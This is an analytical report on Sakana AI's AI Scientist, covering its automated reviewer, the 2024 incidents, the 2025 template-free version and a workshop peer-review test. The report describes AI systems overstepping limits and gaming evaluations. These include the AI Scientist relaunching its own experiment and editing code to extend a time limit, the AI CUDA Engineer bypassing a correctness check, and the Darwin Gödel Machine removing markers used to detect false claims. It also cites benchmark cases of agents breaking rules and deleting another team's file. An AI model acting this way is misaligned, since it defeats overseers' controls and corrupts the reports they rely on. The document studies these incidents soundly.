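1 − (0.52 + 0.17)/2 = 0.655, or 0.66 after rounding

The difference matters to anyone who uses the machine's acceptance as evidence that a paper is good. About 44% of the papers in the 2025 test had been accepted. The table applies both pairs of error rates to a set of 1,000 such papers, of which the conference would have accepted 440 and rejected 560.

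| Reviewer | Accepts, of the 440 accepted papers | Accepts, of the 560 rejected papers | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer | 365 | 291 | 291 of 656 (44%) |
| People | 211 | 95 | 95 of 306 (31%) |

The conference thus rejected over two fifths of the papers that the machine accepted. The share would be higher in normal use, because ICLR accepted 32% of submissions in 2025. Out of 1,000 submissions, a machine with the same error rates would accept 266 of the 320 that the conference accepted and 354 of the 680 that it rejected, so 57% of the machine's acceptances would be wrong. The machine's rejections are more informative, because it rejects few of the papers that the conference accepts.

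The human row is only a rough guide, because the human and AI reviewers judged different papers from different conferences and years, and the human error rates might not hold for ICLR submissions. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact. They chose it because ICLR is the only major machine learning conference that releases all its decisions, while the only modern experiment on how consistent human reviewers are took place at NeurIPS.

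The machine again had a higher F1 than people, 0.67 compared with 0.49, and Lu and colleagues found this difference statistically significant. But a reviewer that accepted every paper in the 2025 test would be right 44% of the time and miss nothing, which gives an F1 of

2 × 0.44 × 1 / (0.44 + 1) = 0.61

On ordinary accuracy, with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, they found no significant difference between people and machine.

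The reviewer's leniency depends heavily on its instructions. In a smaller test, o4-mini with its basic prompt had a false positive rate of 45% and a false negative rate of 15%. Adding a positive instruction changed these to 88% and 0%, so it accepted almost everything. A negative instruction changed them to 18% and 41%, much closer to the human pattern. Balanced accuracy was about the same as with the basic prompt (0.73 and 0.72). Lu and colleagues kept the basic prompt and combined five reviews, which gave the best overall result in that test.

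Since the final version of the reviewer is lenient, its low scores for the template-based papers are fairly strong evidence against them. A high score would be weaker evidence that a paper is good. The reviewer reads only the finished paper, so it can't check the code or experiment logs to see whether the program did what the text describes. Lu and colleagues point out that human reviewers usually work this way too, and suggest giving future versions the logs as well.

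## August 2024: the attempts to extend runtime limits

Some of the AI Scientist's strangest behaviour was in its experiment code, which readers of the finished papers would not have seen. Lu and colleagues report that the system repeatedly launched copies of one experiment, filled nearly a terabyte of storage, and tried to extend time limits that its experiments had exceeded. The evidence indicates that the model edited an experiment file that people had asked it to edit, and no known instruction told it to leave the time limit alone. News sites soon made the broader claim that an AI had rewritten its own code, which this evidence does not support.

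### The incidents

The incidents happened during the experiment stage, when the harness runs code that the model has edited.

In one run, the model added a line to the experiment file that ran the same file again. Each new copy started another, so the number of running programs kept growing until a person intervened. In a published screenshot, the model explains that the change would start the next experiment automatically when the current one finished.

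In another run, the model changed the program to save a checkpoint, a copy of the network's weights, after every update. Researchers usually save one now and then so that they can resume training after a crash. If each checkpoint took up 10 megabytes, for example, 100,000 updates would fill a terabyte.

The model tried to extend the time limit in more than one case. In the published example, it noted that its second run had timed out after 7,200 seconds (two hours) and suggested raising the limit or adding a way to handle time-outs. It then changed the limit to four hours, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour whose co-authors include Cong Lu and Jeff Clune. The model could have made the experiment faster instead, for example by training for fewer steps.

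Lu and colleagues add that the model occasionally imported unfamiliar software libraries, which they considered another safety concern. They don't say how often any of these things happened, which of the four language models was responsible, or whether an edit ever gave an experiment more time.

### How the wording changed

The 2024 paper says the relaunching code was in "the experiment file" and that the system tried to extend the time limit "in some cases". But in the announcement on Sakana AI's website, under "Bloopers", Lu and colleagues described the system as "modifying and launching its own execution script". They mentioned only one case involving the time limit, left out the storage incident, and said the system did such things to increase its chance of success.

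Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the announcement the same week. The final version of Edwards's article, *Research AI system attempts to modify experiment code to extend runtime*, carries a note that the site revised the headline "for clarity and accuracy". Copies on two other sites have what appear to be earlier headlines, *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* (Slashdot) and *Research AI model unexpectedly attempts to modify its own code* (CIRICS). Talk Android used a more dramatic headline, *AI stuns researchers by rewriting its own code to overcome limitations*.

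| Account | Wording |
|---|---|
| Paper, Lu and colleagues | "attempted to edit the code to extend the time limit" |
| Announcement, Lu and colleagues | "tried to modify its own code to extend the timeout period" |
| Ars Technica headline copied by Slashdot | "Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code" |
| Ars Technica headline copied by CIRICS | "unexpectedly attempts to modify its own code" |
| Final Ars Technica headline, Edwards | "attempts to modify experiment code" |
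| Talk Android | "rewriting its own code to overcome limitations" |

The phrase "its own code" could mean either the experiment code the model was writing or the program that runs the AI Scientist. Many readers would assume the second, which sounds much more alarming. Lu and colleagues distinguished between the two in their paper, listing research by the AI Scientist on "its own code" as a possible future direction.

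The final Ars Technica headline is the most accurate of the press versions because it identifies the right code and doesn't imply that the attempt succeeded. But the article wrongly describes the experiment file as the one "that controls how the system operates", which is what the harness does.

### Mowshowitz: an AI seeking resources

Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, treated the incidents as a small example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as money or computing power, because these help with almost any goal. He interpreted the relaunch as the system creating new instances of itself, the checkpoints as the system grabbing unlimited storage, and the time-limit edit as the system deliberately removing a restriction on its computing. Its task was only to write a scientific paper, but it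 had ended up with "more compute, more storage, more copies of itself".

Mowshowitz called the case a harmless toy example and was pleased to have it, since it might warn people about more serious problems later. He was more critical of the researchers for running AI-written code without a proper sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents code from affecting anything outside it.

Some of the people he quotes were more cautious about the model's motives. Anders Sandberg saw a resemblance to EURISKO, a self-modifying program from the late 1970s, but thought the link to instrumental convergence depended on how well the model understood what it was doing. Another commentator, Davidad, found it reassuring that such a crude attempt was easy to spot, but thought this was because the system lacked skill.

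### nostalgebraist: an ordinary edit to an experiment

The most detailed objection was a comment on the post at LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. The commenter, identified in a later reply as nostalgebraist, had examined the code and logs that the AI Scientist team released.

In the released version, the harness enforces the time limit, and the model can't edit the harness. The screenshot shows the model editing the experiment file instead. The edited lines use a timing variable that also appears in the released templates, although none of those templates uses it to enforce a limit. nostalgebraist concluded that an earlier template had probably contained its own time limit. If so, the model changed part of the experiment, as instructed, and did not change the AI Scientist's own program.

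nostalgebraist also found nothing in the released prompts or code comments that told the model to leave the time limit alone, or even mentioned it. The main experiment prompt that Lu and colleagues printed in their appendix is consistent with this. It gives the model a maximum number of runs, the baseline results and the command that will run the experiment, but no time limit. The model may therefore have first learned of the limit from a time-out message, which the system treated as an error to fix. Programmers often fix such errors by allowing more time.

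Nostalgebraist blamed the relaunch on an ambiguous prompt. The model is told that "we will run the command" after each change, and then, in capital letters, that its proposed change must use this command format. This was meant to require that the edited file work with the command, but a model could easily read it as an instruction to put the command into the file. The explanation in the screenshot fits that mistake.

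The storage incident is the weakest part of Mowshowitz's case. An agent seeking resources would want ones that help it reach its goal, but the extra checkpoints used time and disk space for no benefit. nostalgebraist considered them simply bad programming, and another forum member, habryka, agreed.

A more welcome incident also supports this interpretation. Lu and colleagues had forgotten to create an output folder in the grokking template, and in every run that produced a paper, the model noticed the error and fixed it. They called this an unexpected benefit of the lack of guardrails. A missing folder and a time limit both stop an experiment from finishing, and in both cases the model edited the code to get it running. The researchers wanted only the folder fix, but as far as anyone knows, they hadn't told the model which obstacles were deliberate.

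The main gap in nostalgebraist's analysis is that the screenshots don't match anything in the released logs. The time-limit screenshot seems to come from an older version of the code, which could have included a comment protecting the limit. nostalgebraist acknowledged this possibility and asked the developers to clarify on GitHub, which hosts the code. The 2026 account by Dharna and colleagues mentions "hardcoded time limits" but doesn't specify which file contained them.

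### Unwanted behaviour, whatever the cause

Another commenter on the post compared the model to a junior engineer who deals with a failing software test by increasing its time limit or changing what it checks. The engineer mistakes passing the test for the real goal of showing that the software works, and isn't trying to deceive anyone. The commenter thought the model's explanations suggested a similarly shallow understanding of its task, but still considered the result misaligned because the model had treated a barrier that people had set as something to remove.

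This view requires the least evidence, because it depends only on the researchers wanting to keep the limit and the model trying to change it. It is also compatible with almost everything nostalgebraist found. But it gives little basis for predicting what the model would have done if someone had told it that the limit was fixed.

The remedy still depends on the cause. If the model was confused, a clearer prompt might be enough. If it would work around a limit it understood, the limit has to be somewhere the model can't edit. The released version already enforces the limit in the harness, so editing the experiment file can't extend an experiment past two hours.

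### Conflicting accounts of the sandbox

In 2024 Lu and colleagues wrote that the AI Scientist had "minimal direct sandboxing in the code". They recommended that users run it in a container, which isolates software, cap its storage, and block internet access except to the paper index Semantic Scholar. In 2026 the AI Scientist's creators told Dharna and colleagues that they had run its code "within a controlled sandbox". Dharna and colleagues also wrote that the system sometimes targeted the "evaluation sandbox itself".

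Both accounts could be partly true. The software may have had little protection of its own while running on a machine isolated from other systems. But any such sandbox did not prevent a runaway number of programs or nearly a terabyte of checkpoints. The 2024 description is probably the better evidence, since the researchers wrote it closer to the events and were admitting a weakness in their own system.

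The anecdote's title in the 2026 collection, "The AI Scientist Breaks Out of Constraints", is easy to misread, because neither account describes the code reaching anything outside the machine it ran on. The 2024 paper reports that people had to intervene to end the relaunching, while the later account says the script crashed.

Dharna and colleagues say they aimed to verify the historical accuracy of their anecdotes, and they add useful context to some. For example, they correct press reports that GPT-4 had independently decided to hire a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. Researchers had suggested hiring someone and operated the website for the model, although GPT-4 did come up with the lie that it had a vision impairment. Dharna and colleagues' account of the AI Scientist doesn't mention the ambiguous prompt or the apparent lack of any rule protecting the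 time limit.

### Records that would settle the dispute

The screenshots show two edits without most of their context. Several other records would help:

- **The complete prompt.** This should include any text added by Aider, the coding assistant, and any comments near the time limit. It would show whether the model knew that it wasn't supposed to change the limit.
- **The exact code from the run.** The experiment file and harness would show where the limit was and whether the edit could have had any effect. Timestamps would show whether the experiment then ran for longer than two hours.
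- **The model's full output.** It might show whether the model considered a faster experiment or recognised that people had set the limit for a reason. This would be weaker evidence than the prompt, since a model's stated reasoning can be unreliable, as GPT-4's sometimes was in the DiscoPOP search.
- **A record of every time-out.** If the model extended the limit after 2 time-outs out of 500, that would look like an occasional mistake. If it did so after 300, that would look like a habit.
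- **The machine's settings.** Limits on running programs, storage and internet access would show what kind of sandbox existed.

Mowshowitz's interpretation would be much stronger if the prompt had prohibited changes to the limit and the model had acknowledged the rule before breaking it. If the prompt had presented the time-out only as an error to fix, it would be hard to find a better explanation than nostalgebraist's.

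### Evaluation gaming by later systems

Sakana AI soon had a clearer case of reward hacking. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write faster programs for Nvidia's GPUs. After outside users questioned the results, the company acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check. Some of the reported speedups were therefore false.

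Later that year, Sakana AI and Clune's group introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and tests whether new ones are better at programming. In one experiment, the researchers wanted it to stop falsely claiming that it had used its software tools. One version scored well by removing the markers they used to detect false claims, even though they had told it not to. This is stronger evidence of a system breaking a rule than anything published about the AI Scientist's time limit.

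Similar problems occurred outside Sakana AI. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to search for programs that solve mathematical problems. Alex Novikov told Dharna and colleagues that it once tampered with the stored answer used to check its results. Novikov thinks systems whose code is run and scored automatically are especially prone to reward hacking because they have many ways to interfere with the test.

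In these three cases, the change directly improved a score. A longer time limit would only have let the AI Scientist finish its experiment, so the 2024 incident is closer to breaking a constraint than to reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues also distinguish between the two, but they show that the classification can depend on how researchers respond. In one of their examples, agents learning combat in the game StarCraft II left the combat area, which caused the game's built-in AI to take over and win for them. Dharna and colleagues count this as breaking a constraint because the researchers fixed the environment. They would have classed it as reward hacking if the researchers had instead added a penalty to the reward.

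By 2026, evaluators were measuring cheating more systematically. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Another language model reviews the full record of each run, including the model's reasoning. AISI treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. By this standard, the AI Scientist's edit would count as cheating only if the model was not allowed to change the time limit, which is disputed.

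Some newer models broke rules they had clearly recognised. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. By December 2026 it had results for 20 models, including 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven lowest rates were all for models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

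Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

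## 2025: the AI Scientist without human templates

The first AI Scientist could study only topics for which people had already written a working experiment. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement. The system starts from a broad topic, writes its own code and explores several versions of an experiment in parallel. Oxford had a smaller role than in the first version. Yutaro Yamada of Sakana AI wrote the core of the new parallel search. Chris Lu helped start the project, and he and Foerster contributed advice and writing.

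The template-based version read the supplied code first and proposed changes to it. The template-free version begins with a proposal that resembles a paper's abstract, with a hypothesis, a list of experiments and the likely risks. It is instructed to search the literature at least once before it settles on an idea. The instructions still include a request for ideas that can start "from the provided codebase", apparently a leftover. A language model then writes each experiment as a single Python file, without the coding assistant Aider. A vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, checks the graphs.

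### Four stages

| Stage | Work | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get a first version working | The code runs without errors |
| 2 | Tune settings such as the learning rate | Training levels off and the code runs on at least two datasets |
| 3 | Run the main experiments | The budget runs out |
| 4 | Run ablations, which remove or change parts to see what each contributes | The budget runs out |

The rule for stage 2 comes from the main text of the 2026 *Nature* article. In the supplement, Lu and colleagues give a different rule, in which the system moves on when its code beats a baseline on measures that a language model chose just after proposing the idea. Under that rule, the system helps to set the standard its own code has to meet. Yamada and colleagues also describe a check in stage 3, in which the system suggests making experiments more complex if they finish much faster than the time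 allowed.

Each experiment can run for up to an hour. The prompt now includes this limit, unlike the published 2024 experiment prompt, and a separate program checks for time-outs. According to the supplement, the generated code can affect the operating system only by reading and writing files in its own folder. The isolation can't be complete, because the code also downloads datasets from the internet. Lu and colleagues still describe the sandboxing as minimal elsewhere in the supplement.

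### How the tree search works

In the 2024 version, each experiment built on the one before, and Yamada and colleagues found that this often made the research short-sighted. The new version arranges its experiments in a tree. Each node is one experiment, stored with its plan, code, results, graphs and any error message. The system repeats these steps:

1. It chooses several nodes to extend. With a set probability it picks a failed node. Otherwise GPT-4o picks a promising one, based on the results, the training curves and the quality of the graphs.
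2. A language model writes a new version of each chosen experiment, which either repairs the failure or tries to improve on the result.
3. The new experiments run in parallel.
4. The system marks a node as failed if its code crashes or the vision-language model finds a problem with its graphs. A sound experiment can therefore go back for repair because a graph has no legend.

At the end of a stage, a language model picks one node to start the next stage. The system then repeats that node's experiment with different random starting points to see how much the results vary.

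The repeats are needed because the best of many noisy results is often the best only by chance. Suppose twelve versions of an experiment each have a true accuracy of 80%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between runs. The best of the twelve will score about 83% on average, but new runs of the same version will average 80%.

The design borrows from AIDE, a system for machine learning engineering that chooses nodes by a numerical score such as accuracy. Because a single number rarely captures the quality of a research project, the AI Scientist uses a language model to choose nodes instead. Yamada and colleagues also cite MAP-Elites, which preserves the best design of each kind, as an influence, but their tree keeps much less variety because only one node seeds the next stage.

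### Two runs on shortcut learning

A network learns a shortcut when it relies on a clue that happens to go with the right answer. If most of the 7s in its training pictures are red, it may learn to recognise red instead of the shape of a 7.

The *Nature* article illustrates the tree with a run on this problem. The idea was to suppress the features that a network learns fastest, in case those are the shortcuts. In the first node, the system built a set of handwritten digits with biased colours and slowed the learning of certain weights. In later nodes, it tuned the strength of this effect, fixed a crash and made sure every combination of colour and digit appeared in the data. In others, it added two sets of photographs, CelebA (faces) and Waterbirds. The ablations varied settings such as the length of the warm-up period and the strength of the penalty. The published tree does not show whether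 the idea worked.

The supplement has results from another run on shortcuts. Here the system proposed adding a penalty to the loss ℓ:

new loss = ℓ + λ(∂ℓ/∂α)²

The number α controls the suspected shortcut, for example by fading a picture from colour to grey. The derivative ∂ℓ/∂α measures how much the loss changes as the colour fades, so it is zero for a network that ignores colour. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

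The table shows worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut that the network handles worst. Stage 3 tested three versions of the penalty.

| Stage and dataset | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2, coloured digits | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| 2, coloured clothing | 31.5% | 31.1% |
| 3, digits | 100% | 100% in all three versions |
| 3, clothing | 100% | 100% in all three versions |
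| 3, tinted photographs (CIFAR-10) | 80.9% | 81.5%, 79.8% and 71.1% |

The penalty made little difference in stage 2. In stage 3, every method scored 100% on digits and clothing, so those results don't show which method was better. The jump from about 31% to 100% on clothing suggests that the new test was too easy or revealed the answers. On the photographs, the best version beat ordinary training by only 0.6 percentage points, and the supplement doesn't report how much the results varied across repeated runs.

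The "multi-scale" version, which scored 71.1%, was clearly the worst on the photographs. Yet the automated comments on the graphs describe it as having slightly better worst-group accuracy than the others and as improving robustness. The system passes summaries of its experiments and descriptions of its graphs to the model that writes the paper, so a misread graph could lead to a false claim in the paper.

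Lu and colleagues report one of the ten ablation results. In that ablation, overall accuracy on the photographs is 44%, compared with 87% to 92% in stage 3. An ablation should change only one part, so the large drop makes it hard to say what this one measured.

### What people still supply

People choose the topic, write the prompts and set limits on time and the number of experiments. They also pick a language model for each job. Lu and colleagues chose theirs after small trials. For the workshop papers, the prompts included advice on each section and on how to present negative results.

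The prompt also lists ten example datasets from Hugging Face, with code for loading them. If a dataset isn't on Hugging Face, people can download it and add instructions for using it. In the *Nature* article, Lu and colleagues say they usually used Hugging Face but list Waterbirds and CelebA as exceptions, so people had probably prepared both datasets before the shortcut-learning run "introduced" them.

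### The preprint and the *Nature* article describe different systems

The *Nature* article presents the template-free system with newer models than those in the April 2025 preprint. The table compares the two set-ups, and the search settings for the later one come from the supplement.

| | Preprint and workshop test | Later set-up in *Nature* |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing ideas | Not listed | o3 |
| Writing experiment code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 |
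| Criticising code | GPT-4o | o3 |
| Checking graphs | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Maximum experiments per run | 57 | 64 to 72 |
| Chance of choosing a failed node | 100% | 20% |
| Repairs allowed in a row | 3 | 4 |

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May. The workshop test was over by then, so neither model could have helped write the papers for it. The supplement separates the two set-ups, but a reader of only the main text could easily assume that the newer models had produced the accepted paper.

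Some claims and figures also changed. Yamada and colleagues called the accepted paper the "first instance" of a fully AI-generated paper passing peer review, while the *Nature* article calls it "an example". The preprint mentions two batches of about 20 ideas each for the workshop, but the supplement lists batches of 25 and 136.

### Higher scores with newer models

The *Nature* article reports two trends in the quality of the generated papers, both based on scores from the Automated Reviewer, which sees only the finished paper.

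For the first trend, Lu and colleagues ran the AI Scientist with models released between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Scores rose with release date, and a straight line accounts for about half of the variation (R² = 0.517). Each average score covers six papers for the template-free version (two write-ups of each of three ideas) and three for the template-based version. Papers from recent models came close to a score of about 4, which the researchers consider borderline for a workshop and "borderline reject" at a main conference.

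They report a P value below 0.00001, meaning that a trend this strong would almost never arise by chance if scores were unrelated to release date. But the chart has only 13 labelled averages, and an R² of 0.517 across 13 independent points would give a P value of about 0.006. The reported value probably comes from counting each paper separately. Papers by the same model about the same idea aren't independent, so counting them separately overstates the certainty, although 0.006 would still be fairly strong evidence of a trend.

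The cause of the rise is less clear, because the line combines both versions of the system. If the older models mostly ran the template-based version, some of the improvement could come from the tree search rather than from better models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is also on the chart but missing from the supplement's list of models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is on that list but isn't labelled on the chart.

### Higher scores with more experiments

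For the second trend, the researchers kept Claude Sonnet 4 as the model and changed the number of nodes in stages 3 and 4. They tried totals of 4, 8, 16 and 32, split equally between the two stages. More nodes produced higher scores, but all the averages were between 3.2 and 4.0.

The chart gives a sample size of 30 for each budget, but Lu and colleagues explain in the supplement that these are six papers, each reviewed five times. Repeated reviews reduce the noise from the reviewer but don't measure how much the papers vary. If all the variation came from the papers, the true standard error would be √5 (about 2.2) times the one calculated from 30 separate scores.

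The results for smaller budgets also came from the early nodes of the same stage 3 searches. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also lets one lucky or unlucky search affect several points on the chart. The template-free papers behind both trends apparently all concerned shortcut learning, since Lu and colleagues name Waterbirds and CelebA as the datasets for these experiments.

### Will future versions be much better?

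Lu and colleagues write that the first trend "strongly implies" that future versions will be substantially more capable. Sakana AI, in its announcement of the article, called the trend "a clear scaling law". That term usually refers to a measured relationship between performance and a quantity such as computing power or training data. A release date stands in for many changes made by different companies, so it offers little basis for predicting how far scores will rise.

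The trend suggests that this reviewer preferred papers produced by newer models, at least on a few ideas. Those papers may contain better science or may just be better written, and a reviewer that can't see the code has limited means of telling the difference.

The second trend gives little reason to expect large gains from longer searches alone. Three doublings, from 4 nodes to 32, raised the average score by at most 0.8 points, or about 0.27 per doubling. At that rate, raising the average score from 4 to 6, a "weak accept" on the NeurIPS scale, would take at least 7.5 more doublings, to about 5,800 nodes.

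*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) supports part of the prediction. It describes a search in which language models propose ideas and a program tests them by running the code. The scores come from the experiments, so good writing can't raise them. Within ten rounds, the search found a method for further training a language model that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard method. The search also cut the time for a small pre-training task from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. But the models' ideas often stopped improving early, and continued searching only occasionally brought further gains. Training the model that proposed the ideas raised their average quality but not the quality of the best ones, because the model converged on simple ideas.

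Tree search has also worked well for writing scientific software that a program can score. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that uses it for tasks such as forecasting. This shows that tree search can be powerful when success is easy to measure, but choosing a worthwhile research question is a different problem.

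Lu and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that scaling up current methods may not be enough for some parts of research, such as coming up with a truly original hypothesis or judging whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the prediction of a much better AI Scientist may well be right. A more direct test would be to give the strongest current models the same ideas and budgets, then ask researchers to judge the papers and code without knowing which model produced them.

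## March 2025: an AI-written paper in workshop peer review

The team submitted three papers by the template-free version of the AI Scientist to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference to see how people, rather than the Automated Reviewer, would judge them. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance. The team then withdrew it, as it had agreed to before the test began. According to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it otherwise.

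Sakana AI announced the result in March 2025 in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*. The title is misleading, because the workshop never published the AI-written paper. Sakana AI posted it on GitHub instead.

### How the test worked

Workshops are smaller meetings held alongside a conference, usually for early results. This one, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited papers on the limits of deep learning, including reports of ideas that had failed. Sakana AI chose it because it covered a broader range of topics than most workshops.

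The leaders of ICLR and the workshop's organisers agreed to the test. The University of British Columbia's institutional review board, which checks the ethics of research involving people, approved it. The team and the organisers limited the test to three papers to avoid overburdening the reviewers.

The organisers of the I Can't Believe It's Not Better workshop told reviewers in the *Reviewer guidelines* (2025) that 3 of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones, so reviewers knew that any given paper had about a 7% chance of being AI-generated. Anyone who didn't want to review such papers could opt out by 11 February. Yamada and colleagues write at one point that reviewers learned of the experiment only after peer review, but this conflicts with the organisers' notice and with another passage in their paper. If the warning affected reviewers' scores, it probably made them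 stricter.

Everyone involved had agreed that the workshop would reject the AI-generated papers after review, whatever their scores, and keep them off OpenReview, the public website where ICLR posts submissions. The team didn't want to set a precedent for publishing such work before researchers had agreed on standards for it.

This arrangement left out the meta-review, the last step of peer review, in which the organisers normally weigh the reviews and make a decision. Sakana AI acknowledged that the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper at this stage. That seems unlikely, given their remark and the paper's rank. It was in the top 45% of submissions, or roughly 19th out of 43, and about 30 would have got in at the workshop's 70% acceptance rate.

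### Where people made choices

Yamada and colleagues state that nobody edited the code, results, figures or text of the submitted papers. People did decide what the system would work on and which of its papers to submit:

1. They gave the system the workshop's theme, taken from its website.
2. After a first batch of ideas, they changed the prompt to ask for practical uses of deep learning in fields such as finance, agriculture and public health.
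3. They picked three ideas, two from the first batch and one from the second.
4. They ran the whole pipeline several times on each idea, with different random starting points, and chose the best paper from each set.

In the last step, they looked for coherence and scientific quality. Lu and colleagues also list more basic requirements, such as correct formatting and code that ran without errors and implemented the idea. In the abstract of a talk at the workshop, Yamada and colleagues listed the time needed to verify AI output among the remaining challenges.

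They compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' papers are ready to submit. They also argue that the system would have written the same papers without selection, along with many others. That is true, but selection still raises the chance that a submitted paper succeeds. If only one in ten of the system's papers were good enough for the workshop, a paper picked at random would have a 10% chance, but a set of ten would contain at least one good paper 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a careful reader could pick it out.

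Yamada and colleagues say that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed peer review, and that they left the question of how often it could do so for later work.

### What the accepted paper studied

The paper is called "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization". Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A child who can work out 3 + 4 and 5 × 2 can usually learn to work out 3 + 5 × 2, but neural networks often struggle to combine skills in this way.

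The AI Scientist tested an idea for improving this ability in an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time. The network first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It then uses the embedding to update its hidden state, a running summary of what it has read so far. The idea was to add a penalty to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (average change from one step to the next)

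The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The AI Scientist's hypothesis was that a network whose internal representations change less from step to step would be better at combining familiar parts.

The experiments used computer-generated arithmetic expressions. The penalty produced no significant improvement and sometimes made training worse. Expressions with more operators were harder for the network with or without the penalty. The paper concludes that a penalty of this kind may not be enough by itself and may conflict with the main goal of training.

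The original plan included two standard tests of compositional generalisation (SCAN and COGS), machine translation, and a comparison with rival methods, but the finished paper reports only on the arithmetic.

### The errors

When the team examined the paper and its code, they found several problems. The most serious was that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. The test was meant to measure how well the network handled new expressions, but the network had already seen many of them in training.

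The overlap is especially damaging to a negative result, because it can hide a real benefit. Suppose 57% of the test expressions also appeared in training and the network had memorised their answers. If the penalty raised accuracy on the new expressions from 50% to 60%, the overall score would rise only from 78.5% to 82.8%, a gain that could easily be mistaken for chance. The paper is therefore weak evidence that the penalty doesn't work.

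The paper was also unclear about the penalty, which readers would probably assume applied to changes in the hidden state. The code applied it to the input embeddings. In a standard network, a token has the same embedding wherever it appears, so this penalty makes the embeddings of neighbouring symbols, such as a digit and a plus sign, more alike. It is hard to see how that would help, and it might make the symbols harder to tell apart. The team suggested repeating the experiment with the penalty on the hidden state.

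One version of the network used attention, a mechanism for looking back at earlier tokens, and scored 100%. The team's own tests indicated that this was mainly because the task was easy, and accuracy fell significantly on harder expressions. The paper's graph showed the attention version clearly beating the plain LSTM, contrary to the text. One caption also gave a wrong interpretation of the loss on held-out data. The paper credited the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997.

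Despite these problems, Yamada and colleagues called the paper "technically sound" and a borderline acceptance for the workshop. The borderline rating is easier to defend than "technically sound", because a test set that overlaps heavily with the training data is a basic technical fault.

### What the reviewers wrote

Two of the three reviewers allowed the team to publish their reviews, and the third didn't reply. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 liked the simple idea and the careful comparisons, and thought they revealed why the penalty had failed. They asked for a clearer explanation of why the penalty should work and for tests on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Their review describes the penalty as acting on the hidden state, the misunderstanding the team had expected the paper to cause.

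The paper scored 6 in the other published review. The reviewer thought it fitted the workshop's theme well and could prompt a useful discussion, but wanted experiments on other tasks. The reviewer also chose a low confidence rating, which the form defined as meaning that the reviewer had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper.

Neither review mentions the overlap between training and test data, which would have been difficult to find without the code. Buntz (2025), in *Sakana AI claims first fully AI-generated paper passes peer review*, reports that reviewers criticised the paper's imprecise account of hidden states and its contradictory claims about attention. Those points don't appear in either published review, but they closely match the team's own comments, which Sakana AI released alongside the paper, so Buntz may have confused those comments with the reviews.

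The scores are good evidence that the paper looked like a reasonable workshop contribution to its reviewers, but much weaker evidence that its findings were correct. The same limit applies to review scores for many papers written by people.

### How much one acceptance out of three shows

Because the workshop accepted 70% of papers, one acceptance is not a demanding target. Suppose a research group submits three typical papers, each with an independent 70% chance. The chance of at least one acceptance is

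1 − 0.3³ = 0.973

or about 97%. The chance of one acceptance or none is

0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.216

or about 22%. The AI Scientist's result was therefore below average for three typical submissions, but a human group would do no better more than a fifth of the time. The table gives the full range of outcomes, along with those for the main ICLR conference, which accepted 32% of papers that year.

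| Papers accepted out of three | At a 70% acceptance rate | At a 32% acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 31% |
| One | 19% | 44% |
| Two | 44% | 21% |
| Three | 34% | 3% |

Three papers are too few to estimate a success rate. With one success in three attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 91%, and that rate covers only papers that people had picked as the best of several. The result does make a near-zero success rate unlikely for such papers. If each had a 5% chance, for example, at least one of the three would succeed only 14% of the time.

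The figures for the main conference describe typical submissions, and the AI Scientist's papers would probably have done worse. Members of the team reviewed all three by the main conference's standards and concluded that none met them. They seem to have become more critical of the two unsuccessful papers. In March 2025 Sakana AI suggested that all three might qualify for a workshop, but Yamada et al. and Lu et al. later wrote that only one did.

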